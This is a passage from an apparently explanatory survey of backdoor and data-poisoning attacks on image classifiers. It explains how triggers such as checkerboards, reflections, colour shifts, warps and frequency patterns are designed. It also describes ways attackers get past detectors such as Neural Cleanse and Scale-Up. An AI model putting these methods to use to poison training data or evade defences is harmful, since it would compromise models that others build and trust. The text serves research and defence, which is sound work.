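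The attacker does not know Σ, so Yang and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. They use the same pattern g in all three colour channels, which makes the trigger a pattern of light and dark. They also assume that natural images are locally smooth, meaning that each pixel tends to resemble the four pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. With these assumptions, the expression to maximise becomes

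λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers every pair of neighbouring pixels and the second covers every pixel. The constants λ and β are positive.

Every entry of g lies between −1 and 1, so a squared difference can be at most 4 and a squared entry at most 1. The checkerboard

g(u,v) = (−1)^(u+v)

where u is the row and v is the column, reaches both limits everywhere. A step to any of the four neighbours changes u + v by one and so flips the sign. The only other pattern that reaches both limits is the same checkerboard with all signs reversed. The values of λ and β make no difference, so the attacker has nothing to tune.

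The result depends on which pixels count as neighbours. On a checkerboard, diagonal neighbours have the same value. If the model of natural images also includes diagonal pairs, and gives them more than about half the weight of horizontal and vertical pairs, stripes one pixel wide score higher than the checkerboard.

In SIG, a sine with f = 6 on an image 32 pixels wide puts neighbouring columns 67.5 degrees apart in the wave's cycle. At a peak strength of 1, the average squared difference between them is 1 − cos 67.5°, or about 0.62. Pixels in the same column do not differ, so 0.62 is also the total. By the same measure, the checkerboard's total is 8 (4 horizontally and 4 vertically), about 13 times as much.

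Comparing the two triggers at equal peak strength slightly favours the checkerboard, because every pixel is at the peak, while a sine is below its peak for most of its cycle. At a strength of 10 and before clipping, the checkerboard has a PSNR of about 28 dB and the sine about 31 dB. At equal PSNR, the checkerboard's score would be about 6.5 times the sine's. The measure also fits BackdoorBench's finding that SIG works better at higher frequencies, since raising f from 1 to 5 increases the sine's score from 0.02 to 0.44.

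### How well Checkerboard worked

Yang and colleagues compared Checkerboard with nine other clean-label attacks, with ResNet-18 as the victim model. The table gives success rates when the test trigger was as strong as the training trigger. IN-100 contains larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows the best result on each dataset among six other attacks, including Narcissus and COMBAT, held to the same maximum strength.

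| Dataset | Images altered | Share of target class | Strength | Checkerboard | SIG | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 95.72% | 0.36% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10 | 96.39% | 0.35% | 11.42% |
| CelebA | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 100% | 7.17% | 47.82% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 16 | 83.76% | 0.11% | 57.68% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Networks trained without poison assigned at most 5.2% of checkerboard images to the target class, so the attack depends on the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, a single altered image among 50,000 gave a success rate of 74%. Making the poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second, whereas most of the attacks that train or optimise something took from about 15 minutes to a day.

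BAAT outperformed Checkerboard on IN-100, reaching 93%. It edits visible attributes of the pictured object and has no limit on pixel changes.

SIG was also designed to alter a much larger share of the class, with a much stronger wave, than the CIFAR-10 budget allows. When Yang and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images and used the published settings for SIG and COMBAT, SIG succeeded on 92.5% of triggered images, COMBAT on 92.2%, and Checkerboard, at a strength of 16, on 100%. Checkerboard's main advantage is therefore that it needs very few images. The SIG figure is uncertain, since Nguyen and colleagues reported 61% and BackdoorBench 83% for the same number of altered images.

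To test the derivation, Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned images and a strength of 10. The middle column gives the neighbour measure from above for the six patterns with a simple definition, ignoring image edges.

| Pattern | Squared neighbour difference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 1.3 | 0.64% |
| Random pixels of −1 or 1 | 4 | 4.15% |
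| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 4 | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 8 | 95.72% |
| Computed from real images, colours free to differ | – | 10.23% |
| Computed from real images, same in all colours | – | 93.48% |

The checkerboard worked best, as the derivation predicts. The last row also gives some support to the smoothness assumption. Yang and colleagues computed that row's pattern from the measured covariance of all 50,000 training images. It looked like an irregular checkerboard and worked almost as well as the regular one.

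But the measure does not explain how easily a network learns a pattern. Four of the patterns score 4, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Horizontal and vertical stripes are the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. The pattern with free colours, which came from the more general version of the objective, barely worked.

Regularity may be part of the missing explanation. Training pipelines usually flip and shift images at random. A shifted checkerboard stays a checkerboard, though its signs may reverse, whereas shifted random pixels form a new pattern. This would explain why the random patterns failed, but not why the two kinds of stripes performed differently.

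Yang and colleagues say they derived only how separable the trigger is and used experiments to test whether a network learns it. Their formula compares a set of clean images with the same set after the trigger is added to every image, whereas the victim's training set has only 20 triggered images, all in one class. The formula doesn't describe how training uses those 20 images.

The type of network also matters. With 20 poisoned images, Checkerboard succeeded on 89% to 99% of triggered images in four convolutional networks. It reached only 50% in CCT and 36% in ViT-Small, two transformers that compare distant parts of an image from the first layers on. With 100 poisoned images, these rates rose to 76% and 54%, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised them to nearly 100% and 95%.

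Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and the two transformers trained on it were also less accurate on clean images. A test on IN-100 supports this explanation: Swin-T, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, learned the trigger almost as well as a similarly pretrained convolutional network, with a success rate of 79% compared with 82%.

The fine alternation that makes the checkerboard stand out is also a weakness, because strong blurring removes it.

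### When training and test triggers differ in strength

Several of these attacks use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, as Chen and colleagues and Barni and colleagues did earlier. Zeng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that test inputs get less scrutiny than training data because they arrive continuously and often need an immediate answer.

Clean-label attacks especially need the extra strength. During training, the trigger appears on ships, whose features also point to "ship". At test time it appears on a dog, whose features point to another class, so a trigger strong enough to be learned may be too weak to override those features. Tsipras and colleagues trained with a faint corner pattern and tested with a fully visible one. The visible pattern succeeded on nearly all images whenever the faint one had succeeded on more than 20%. Yang and colleagues trained a network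 with a checkerboard of strength 4. The checkerboard succeeded on 37% of images at that strength and on 96% at strength 10.

Published results can be hard to compare for this reason. Here are the results that three groups obtained for Narcissus on CIFAR-10:

| Tested by | Images altered | Training strength | Test strength | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16 | 48 | 97.36% |
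| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 16 | 16 | 47.86% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 2,500 | 10 | 10 | 89.09% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.53% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.97% |

Removing the threefold amplification probably accounts for much of the drop from 97% to 48%, but it cannot account for the whole range of results. Yang and colleagues used a weaker training trigger, slightly fewer images and a different target class, and found that even moderate amplification made almost no difference. Amplifying the trigger at test time helps only if the network has already learned the pattern.

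*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger become unreliable when the test trigger does not match the training trigger, and proposed using this as a defence. The paper considered mismatches in the trigger's appearance and position, whereas a change of strength leaves the pattern intact.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied trigger strength systematically in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They write that earlier researchers commonly believed attacks work best when the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. This overstates the consensus, because many attacks already amplified the trigger at test time. Shokri Kalisa (2023) had also questioned the need for equal strengths in a thesis on federated learning, where many participants train one model without sharing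 their data.

More surprisingly, Lin and colleagues found that if a network learns a strong trigger during training, an attacker can use a weaker one at test time to become much harder to detect while giving up only a little success. They tested this with Scale-Up, a detector that multiplies an input's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. When both triggers had full strength, Scale-Up's AUC was 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When only the test trigger was reduced to 70%, the AUC fell to 0.62, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%.

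## How can a reflection, a colour filter, a style or a warp serve as a trigger?

SIG, Narcissus and Checkerboard add the same pattern to every image, so a defender who learns the pattern can subtract it. A filter-style trigger, such as a tint or a slight distortion, leaves no single pattern to subtract. The altered image can also pass for an ordinary photograph, since people expect reflections and odd colours in photographs but not regular stripes.

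A tint or a warp leaves several traces in an image, and the network may learn the easiest one instead of the rule the attacker intended. The more elaborate attacks therefore change both the data and the training procedure, while SIG changes only the data.

### Reflections in glass

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, made training images look as if someone had photographed them through a window. Their attack, Refool, adds a second picture x_R to the image x:

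x′ = x + x_R ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, and k determines how each point of the second picture spreads over the result. The attacker chooses k at random from three models of how glass reflects:

- If the reflected scene is as sharp as the main subject, k is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4, which makes the reflection faint.
- If the reflected scene is out of focus, k is a Gaussian blur with a width between 1 and 5.
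- If the glass is thick, both of its surfaces reflect, so k produces two faint copies of the scene, shifted by 3 to 8 pixels.

In this formula the residual does not depend on x. It varies because the attacker uses a different reflection each time, so Refool is more like Blend with many keys than like a colour filter. This variety still makes the trigger hard to remove. Liu and colleagues cut SIG's success rate from 73% to 17% by subtracting the known wave from the images, but running reflection-removal software on Refool images lowered the rate only from 92% to 85%.

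Some pictures work better as reflections than others, so Liu and colleagues searched for good ones among 5,000 candidates from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday photographs. They added 200 of them to training images, trained a network and counted how many validation images each reflection caused the network to assign to the target class. They then kept the best and repeated the process, giving untried candidates a middling score so that some of them would be tried. Nine rounds on German traffic signs were enough, and they reused the same 200 pictures on the other datasets. The attacker therefore has to train networks to choose the pictures, but does not need the victim's data to do so.

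Refool is a clean-label attack, and the victim trains the network in the usual way. The table gives success rates when 20% of the target class carried the trigger.

| Dataset | Share of whole set | SIG | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 3.16% | 73% | 92% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 2.31% | 52% | 86% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 0.91% | 57% | 92% |
| Celebrity faces (PubFig) | 0.57% | 69% | 81% |
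| 12 ImageNet classes, ResNet-34 | 3.27% | 64% | 82% |
| 12 ImageNet classes, DenseNet | 3.27% | 68% | 75% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. The comparison favours Refool, because Liu and colleagues selected its reflections for effectiveness but used SIG with its published settings. They also used a ResNet-34 to make the selection. On ImageNet, Refool's lead over SIG was 18 points with ResNet-34 but only 7 with DenseNet, so part of the advantage may depend on the network.

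The type of reflection made little difference to the attack's success rate. On the German signs, sharp reflections alone succeeded on 87% of images, and blurred or doubled ones on 90%. Blurred reflections also changed the images least, with a PSNR of 27.5 dB compared with 23.0 dB for doubled ones.

At test time, Liu and colleagues drew reflections from the same 200 pictures. A network that learned to respond to reflections in general might also misclassify ordinary photographs taken through glass, which could alert the victim.

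### Photo filters

A photo-editing filter recomputes the colour of every pixel by a fixed rule. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers to test a scanner for backdoored models. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast. The Gotham filter makes it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tone.

They poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the whole training set and gave the filtered images the target label. The attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered images without reducing clean accuracy. Their threat model gives the attacker full access to training, but the attack needs only altered and relabelled data. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoored models, also uses filters as triggers.

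Strong filters cause many errors even in networks that have no backdoor. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on clean CIFAR-10 networks that were more than 91% accurate on ordinary images. They correctly classified only 30% to 35% of images with an Instagram filter and 41% to 51% of images with a reflection. If the errors under the filter were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 7% of filtered images would be assigned to the target class by chance. This is far below the attack's 99% success rate, so the backdoor accounts for most of that success.

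An attacker can also design a filter for a particular model. *Kaleidoscope* (2023) describes a way to compute filters for the red, green and blue channels while limiting how unnatural the picture looks. The attack succeeded on more than 84% of images in physical tests under different lighting and camera angles.

### One shift for every colour

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, reduced the filter to three numbers. They describe each pixel p by three coordinates in a colour space and add the same shift t to all of them:

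p′ = p + t, with t = (t₁, t₂, t₃)

In the RGB colour space, where the coordinates are the amounts of red, green and blue, the trigger has the additive form x + v, with the same change at every pixel. Jiang and colleagues present their main results in LUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour and is designed to approximate human perception. A fixed shift in LUV changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by amounts that depend on its original colour.

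A large shift is easy to learn but looks unnatural, so the attacker has to compromise. Jiang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate shifts through the three-dimensional space. At each step, every candidate moves partly toward its own best position so far and partly toward the group's best position so far.

To score a candidate, the attacker trains a surrogate model for a few passes on data containing that trigger and measures the loss on the poisoned images. A lower loss means the surrogate learns the trigger more easily. The attacker adds a penalty if the triggered images differ too much from the originals according to PSNR, SSIM (which compares local structure) or LPIPS (which compares the features that a trained network extracts).

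The attacker needs no control over the victim's training and no knowledge of the victim's model. The attack is dirty-label and poisons 5% of the whole training set. The table compares three ways of choosing the shift.

| Way of choosing the shift | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet | Search time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 97.55% | 96.27% | 99.70% | 98.16% | 1.8 hours |
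| Grid search | 98.17% | 98.01% | 99.24% | 99.39% | 5.3 hours |
| Random | 92.02% | 83.54% | 91.33% | 87.09% | – |

A random shift already worked on most images, and the search improved on that. Only three numbers had to be chosen, so an exhaustive grid search did about as well as the swarm, and its main drawback was that it took longer. At a 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 points on ImageNet. At 3%, the attack still succeeded on 93% to 96% of images.

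A colour trigger can survive the random colour changes that training pipelines often apply. When Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training, the attack still succeeded on 82% to 97% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the colour space. They suggest that triggered and ordinary images keep distinct ranges of colour even after these changes.

The trigger also survived JPEG compression, with a success rate of 97%, whereas an ordinary photo filter's rate fell from 99% to 23%. JPEG mainly discards fine detail and keeps average colours, which may explain why the uniform shift survived. It does not explain why the filter, which also changes colours, did so badly. Jiang and colleagues credit their search for the difference, but the score it uses measures how easily a network learns the shift, not how well the shift survives compression.

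### A sunset style, and the shortcut hidden in it

DFST, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, uses a generative network called CycleGAN to make each picture look as if it was taken at sunset. CycleGAN contains two generators, one that turns ordinary images into sunset images and one that does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce convincing results. CycleGAN also requires an image converted to a sunset and back to match the original, so it does not need pairs of photographs showing the same scene in both styles.

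For DFST, Cheng and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the images from each class. The attacker keeps the resulting sunset generator secret. DFST falls between a fixed transformation and the generated patterns of sample-specific attacks, because it applies one style to every image but uses an entire network to define that style.

They first tried ordinary dirty-label poisoning, which they say typically poisons 2% of the training set. The attack worked, but the network had learned that triggered images are purplish instead of learning the sunset style, and a plain purple filter activated the backdoor just as well. A defender can find such a filter much more easily than a whole generator.

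Their remedy, which they call detoxification, repeats four steps:

1. The attacker compares the network's internal activations on ordinary images and on their sunset versions. A neuron counts as compromised if its activation rises sharply, both relative to its usual value and relative to the largest activation in its layer.
2. The attacker trains a second image-changing network, the feature injector, to excite the compromised neurons and produce the target class while leaving other neurons and the general look of the picture alone. The injector thereby reconstructs the shortcut, such as the purple tint.
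3. The attacker adds images with this shortcut to the training set under their correct labels.
4. The attacker retrains the network, which now has to stop treating the shortcut as a sign of the target class.

The network may then learn another shortcut, so the attacker repeats the steps until the injector finds no simple shortcut or the computing budget runs out. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the first two rounds removed features that were mostly colour filters, and the third removed a subtler feature. The method can remove only shortcuts that the injector can reproduce. Cheng and colleagues made the injector slightly simpler than the sunset generator, because otherwise it might reproduce the sunset style itself.

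After the initial poisoning, DFST succeeded on 98% to nearly 100% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 99% on ImageNet, and 85% and 92% on two face recognition networks. Each figure comes from 200 test images. On the six CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, success and clean accuracy changed little during detoxification. Clean networks recognised 55% to 61% of CIFAR-10 images restyled as sunsets. They recognised fewer images with Instagram filters or reflections, and far more unaltered images.

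The attacker needs full control of training and considerable computing time. On one graphics card, CycleGAN took about five hours, poisoning took up to 1.5 hours, and detoxification took between 1 and 2.5 hours.

### WaNet's warp

WaNet stretches the image slightly and unevenly. Nguyen and Tran chose this trigger because people readily notice something that does not belong in a picture, such as stripes, but rarely notice a small change of shape. They avoided rotations and changes of perspective because a camera produces these whenever the photographer moves, and an ordinary photograph might then carry the trigger by accident.

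The attacker constructs the warp as follows:

1. The attacker lays a grid of k × k control points over the image and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
2. The attacker divides all the displacements by their mean absolute value and multiplies them by a strength s, so that their average size is s.
3. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the control points, gives a displacement for every pixel in the image.
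4. The attacker clips any displacement that would point outside the image.

In symbols, the field of displacements is

M = φ(↑(ψ(R) × s))

where R is the random k × k × 2 grid, ψ is the division in step 2, ↑ is the interpolation and φ is the clipping.

To apply the warp, the attacker gives each pixel of the new image the value at the displaced position in the original. If this position lies between pixels, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. For example, if a pixel takes its value from half a pixel to its right, and the original values of that pixel and its right-hand neighbour are 40 and 200, the new value is 120.

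Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, which moves the control points by about half a pixel on average in each direction. The attacker draws M once and uses it for every image, in training and at test time. The warp's strength matters more than its exact shape, which has little effect on the success rate. Eight CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different random field, had an average success rate of 99.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The warp is almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75, but if either is too small, the network cannot distinguish warped images from ordinary ones and the attack weakens.

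### Making the network learn one warp

Nguyen and Tran began with ordinary dirty-label poisoning, and clean accuracy and attack success were both high. They then ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network whose target class was "airplane", looking for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify other images as airplanes. The pattern was a scattering of dots with no warping, much smaller than the large, roughly airplane-shaped pattern found for a clean network.

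The averaging in the example above may be one source of the pixel-level artefacts that the network had learned instead of the warp. Taking a value from between two pixels blends them, which softens edges and fine texture in much the same way for any warp. A network can detect this softening without learning which way the picture has moved.

The solution, called the noise mode, adds training images that carry other warps and keep their true labels. For each training image x with label y, the attacker chooses one of three versions at random:

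- With probability ρₐ, the network trains on x warped by M, labelled as the target class.
- With probability ρₙ, it trains on x warped by M + R′, labelled y. R′ is a new random displacement for every pixel.
- Otherwise, it trains on the original x, labelled y.

The images in the noise mode have also been resampled, so they contain similar artefacts, but these now appear with every label. To reduce its loss, the network has to distinguish M from other warps. After this training, the smallest pattern Neural Cleanse could find looked much like the one for a clean network.

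Nguyen and Tran set ρₐ to 0.1 and ρₙ to 0.2. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 5,000 carry the trigger, 10,000 carry other warps and 35,000 are unchanged. The last column shows how often the network classified images correctly when they carried a warp other than the trigger.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
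| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

They also tested a version in which the warp makes the network output the class after the true one in the list, instead of a single target class. The success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CelebA, both close to clean accuracy. This makes sense, because the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one.

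The noise mode makes WaNet much more demanding for the attacker than SIG. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model. An attacker who can only supply data could in principle include the extra warped images, but would have to alter about 30% of the training set and mislabel a third of the altered images. SIG's original traffic-sign experiment altered 1.25% of the training set and mislabelled none of the images.

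### Fewer colour levels

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, relied on another limit of human vision, which is that people hardly notice a small reduction in the number of colours. "Bpp" stands for bits per pixel. An ordinary image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. The attack rounds every value to the nearest of 2ᵈ levels:

T(x) = 255 · round(x(2ᵈ − 1)/255) / (2ᵈ − 1)

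The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart. A value of 128 becomes roughly 132, and no value moves by more than about 4. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over this range, the PSNR is about 41 dB, compared with 25 dB for SIG on traffic signs.

Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands. To prevent this, the attack uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to neighbours not yet processed. If one pixel is slightly too bright, the next ones tend to be slightly darker, so the average colour of the area stays right. Dithering makes the individual errors a little larger but much harder to see.

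Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training has trouble converging on such a small change, and that Neural Cleanse detected a network trained that way. Their solution resembles the noise mode. They use contrastive learning, which pulls the network's internal features together for images of the same class and pushes them apart for different classes. During this training, they add adversarial perturbations that push images toward the target class, and treat the results as negative examples. The network learns to ignore these other small changes and respond to the reduced colours.

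The attacker needs full control of training here too. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the share of training devoted to triggered images from 2.5% to 30%. The attack's success rate was low when the share was small, but clean accuracy barely changed. In their main experiments, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of MNIST images and more than 99.9% of images in CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a network with no backdoor. The attack worked with up to 6 bits per colour value, but success dropped at 7 bits, when the triggered image is almost identical to the original.

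### Can people see the trigger?

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot five triggers. For each trigger, they took 25 traffic-sign images, added the trigger to a copy of each and mixed the 50 pictures together. They explained to 40 participants how the attack worked and asked them to judge whether each picture was genuine. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. Wang and colleagues later repeated the test and added their own trigger.

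| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images | All images, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Refool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | – | – | – | 49.4% |

Participants recognised SIG's stripes almost every time, although Barni and colleagues had described them as nearly invisible. They also spotted nearly all of Refool's reflections, but mistook 13% of clean images for triggered ones, perhaps because some real photographs contain glare. They made far more mistakes with WaNet, but still gave the right answer 72% of the time. The warped signs they identified most easily had a circle that was not quite round or an edge that curved slightly. Traffic signs may therefore be a hard test for a warp, since people know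 what shape they should be. With BppAttack, the participants did no better than guessing.

The two tests gave very similar results for the five triggers they share, even though each team was promoting its own attack. Both tests were stricter than everyday inspection because the participants knew which kind of change to look for. Someone checking a training set would not know this and might overlook a reflection that a trained participant would catch. But both tests used only 25 small pictures of one kind of object, so they provide little evidence about larger photographs.

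Nguyen and Tran also tested whether the warp still works after an image is photographed. They displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target class. With 50 images, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 86% and 99%. The triggered images had been warped digitally before they were displayed, so the test does not show that anyone could warp a real object or scene in the required way. The result may also depend on the set-up, since Jiang and colleagues later found that JPEG compression alone cut WaNet's success rate from 96% to 13%.

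## What does a trigger look like in the frequency spectrum, and can it be hidden there?

A trigger that people overlook in an image may still stand out when a program splits the image into waves of different frequencies. Defenders have used this to detect poisoned images, and attackers have responded by designing triggers directly in the frequency spectrum.

### Images as sums of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns instead of a grid of pixel values. An image of N × N pixels needs N² patterns. Each is identified by two numbers from 0 to N − 1, where k₁ is the number of half-cycles from top to bottom and k₂ is the number from left to right. Pattern (0, 0) is flat and represents the average brightness. Pattern (0, 2) goes from bright to dark and back to bright across the image. The highest-frequency pattern changes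 sign at every pixel.

The coefficient X(k₁, k₂) measures how much of a pattern the image contains:

X(k₁, k₂) = w(k₁) w(k₂) Σ x(m, n) cos[π(m + ½)k₁/N] cos[π(n + ½)k₂/N]

The sum covers every row m and column n. The weight w(0) is √(1/N), and every other weight is √(2/N). Papers scale the transform differently, but with this scaling the squared changes to the coefficients add up to the same total as the squared changes to the pixels. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. The DCT is also linear, so the spectrum of x + v is the spectrum of x plus the spectrum of v.

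Most neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so most of the image's energy is at low frequencies. On average, the energy at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the energy. Because high frequencies contain very little energy, a small addition there is easy to notice.

SIG's sine makes six complete cycles across a 32-pixel traffic sign and is the same in every row. The Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT that uses both sines and cosines, places all the sine's energy at one horizontal frequency. The DCT uses only cosines, so it spreads that energy over several coefficients, which lie around (0, 12) because the DCT counts half-cycles. About 87% of the energy falls on the three coefficients from (0, 11) to (0, 13). At Δ = 20, before clipping, the trigger changes each of these three by roughly 230 to 250.

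In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images with and without each of several triggers. SIG changed the average spectrum more than the attacks designed in the frequency domain did.

### A detector for high-frequency traces

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined the spectra of eight triggers: the BadNets white square, a coloured square, a watermark, the Hello Kitty blend, a small picture of an ordinary object, two kinds of optimised faint noise, and facial features added by a GAN. All eight left strong high-frequency traces, for different reasons:

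- A small patch has sharp edges, and sharp edges need high frequencies.
- A watermark or a blended picture is unrelated to the image beneath it, so neighbouring pixels become less alike.
- Optimised noise consists largely of high frequencies to begin with.
- A GAN enlarges a small internal representation into a full image, and this enlargement leaves regular fine-scale traces.

SIG was not among the eight. Its wave lies well below the highest frequencies, so the results are little help in judging whether this method would detect it.

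Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the spectra of clean images from those of altered ones. They altered the training images in five generic ways, by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture, and used none of the eight triggers. The classifier detected 98.5% of triggered images on average across three datasets. A similar classifier trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images detected between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

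The detection rate does not include false alarms. Half the images in each test were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the detection rate and the overall accuracy. In the table, "adjusted" means that Zeng and colleagues trained the detector further on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered images detected | Clean images flagged |
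|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 2% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 93–100% | 12% |
| PubFig faces | PubFig faces | 97–100% | 1% in most tests |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 96–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | German traffic signs | 46–100% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese traffic signs | 86–100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, adjusted | Chinese traffic signs | 84–100% | 25% |

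On a new dataset, the detector still found most triggers, but only because it flagged most images, clean or not. Adjusting it helped, although its detection rate for Blend on German traffic signs fell to 46%. Even the 2% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 matters when poisoned images are rare. If 500 of 50,000 training images carry a trigger, the detector would flag over 1,100 clean images along with them. A trainer can discard that many without losing much training data, but the flags alone would not prove that anyone had poisoned the data.

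### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues next looked for a trigger that their own detector would miss. They wrote the task as two nested optimisation problems. The outer one chooses the trigger δ:

minimise Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θₚ), t) + λΩ(δ)

L is the loss, t is the target class, Ω measures how rough the trigger is and λ sets how much roughness counts. The inner problem determines θₚ, the parameters of a network trained on clean images and on images poisoned with δ:

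θₚ = arg min [Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(xⱼ + δ; θ), t)]

An exact solution would require training a new network for every candidate trigger. Zeng and colleagues used a shortcut based on a single clean network:

1. They start with a blank trigger and a random target class.
2. For each image, they compute a small change that pushes the clean network toward the target class.
3. They blur this change with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and add the result to the trigger.
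4. After each pass through the images, they count how many the trigger causes the network to misclassify. The class that receives most of these errors becomes the new target.
5. They stop when the trigger causes enough errors.

The method therefore largely determines the target class. It also selects triggers that already fool a clean network, so some of the attack's success may not depend on the poisoning.

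With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the smooth trigger succeeded on 97.25% of images. Clean accuracy was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% without an attack. Triggers made by blurring random patterns or ordinary pictures worked on only 76% of images on average and lowered clean accuracy to 76%.

On German traffic signs, the original detector detected 55% of images with the smooth trigger. After Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples of that trigger, it detected 86%. Rejecting the flagged images at test time cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 13%.

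On CIFAR-10, a detector retrained on a simple blurred trigger recognised that trigger but missed other smooth ones, while one retrained on the optimised trigger also detected 89% of images with blurred triggers absent from its training data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the optimised trigger is the hardest to tell from clean images, so a detector that can recognise it can also recognise easier ones.

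### FTrojan: changing two coefficients

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, took the opposite approach and put the trigger in the middle and high frequencies. (They are not the Wang and Yao who developed Neural Cleanse.) Their attack, FTrojan, works as follows:

1. The attacker converts the image from red, green and blue to YUV, which separates brightness (Y) from two colour channels (U and V). People see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness.
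2. The attacker divides the U and V channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and applies the DCT to each block.
3. In every block, the attacker changes the coefficients (15, 15) and (31, 31) by a fixed amount, 30 for small images and 50 for large ones.
4. The attacker reverses both transforms.

A change of 30 is about an eighth of the change SIG's sine makes to each of its three main coefficients. It shifts each U or V value by at most 4 levels.

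Because the DCT is linear, FTrojan adds the same pixel pattern to every image, apart from rounding and clipping, so it has the form x + v, like SIG. The wave for (31, 31) is a one-pixel checkerboard that fades toward the edges of the block. It closely resembles the trigger that Yang and colleagues derived by a different method five years later.

FTrojan is a dirty-label attack. With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, it succeeded on more than 99% of images in all five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 40.9 dB, compared with 25.2 dB for SIG.

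Wang and colleagues write that the U and V colour channels hide the trigger better than red, green and blue do. Their RGB version has the higher PSNR, though, at 45.7 dB on CIFAR-10. Converting U and V back to RGB enlarges the change, which lowers PSNR. The argument for YUV is based on what people can see, which PSNR does not measure.

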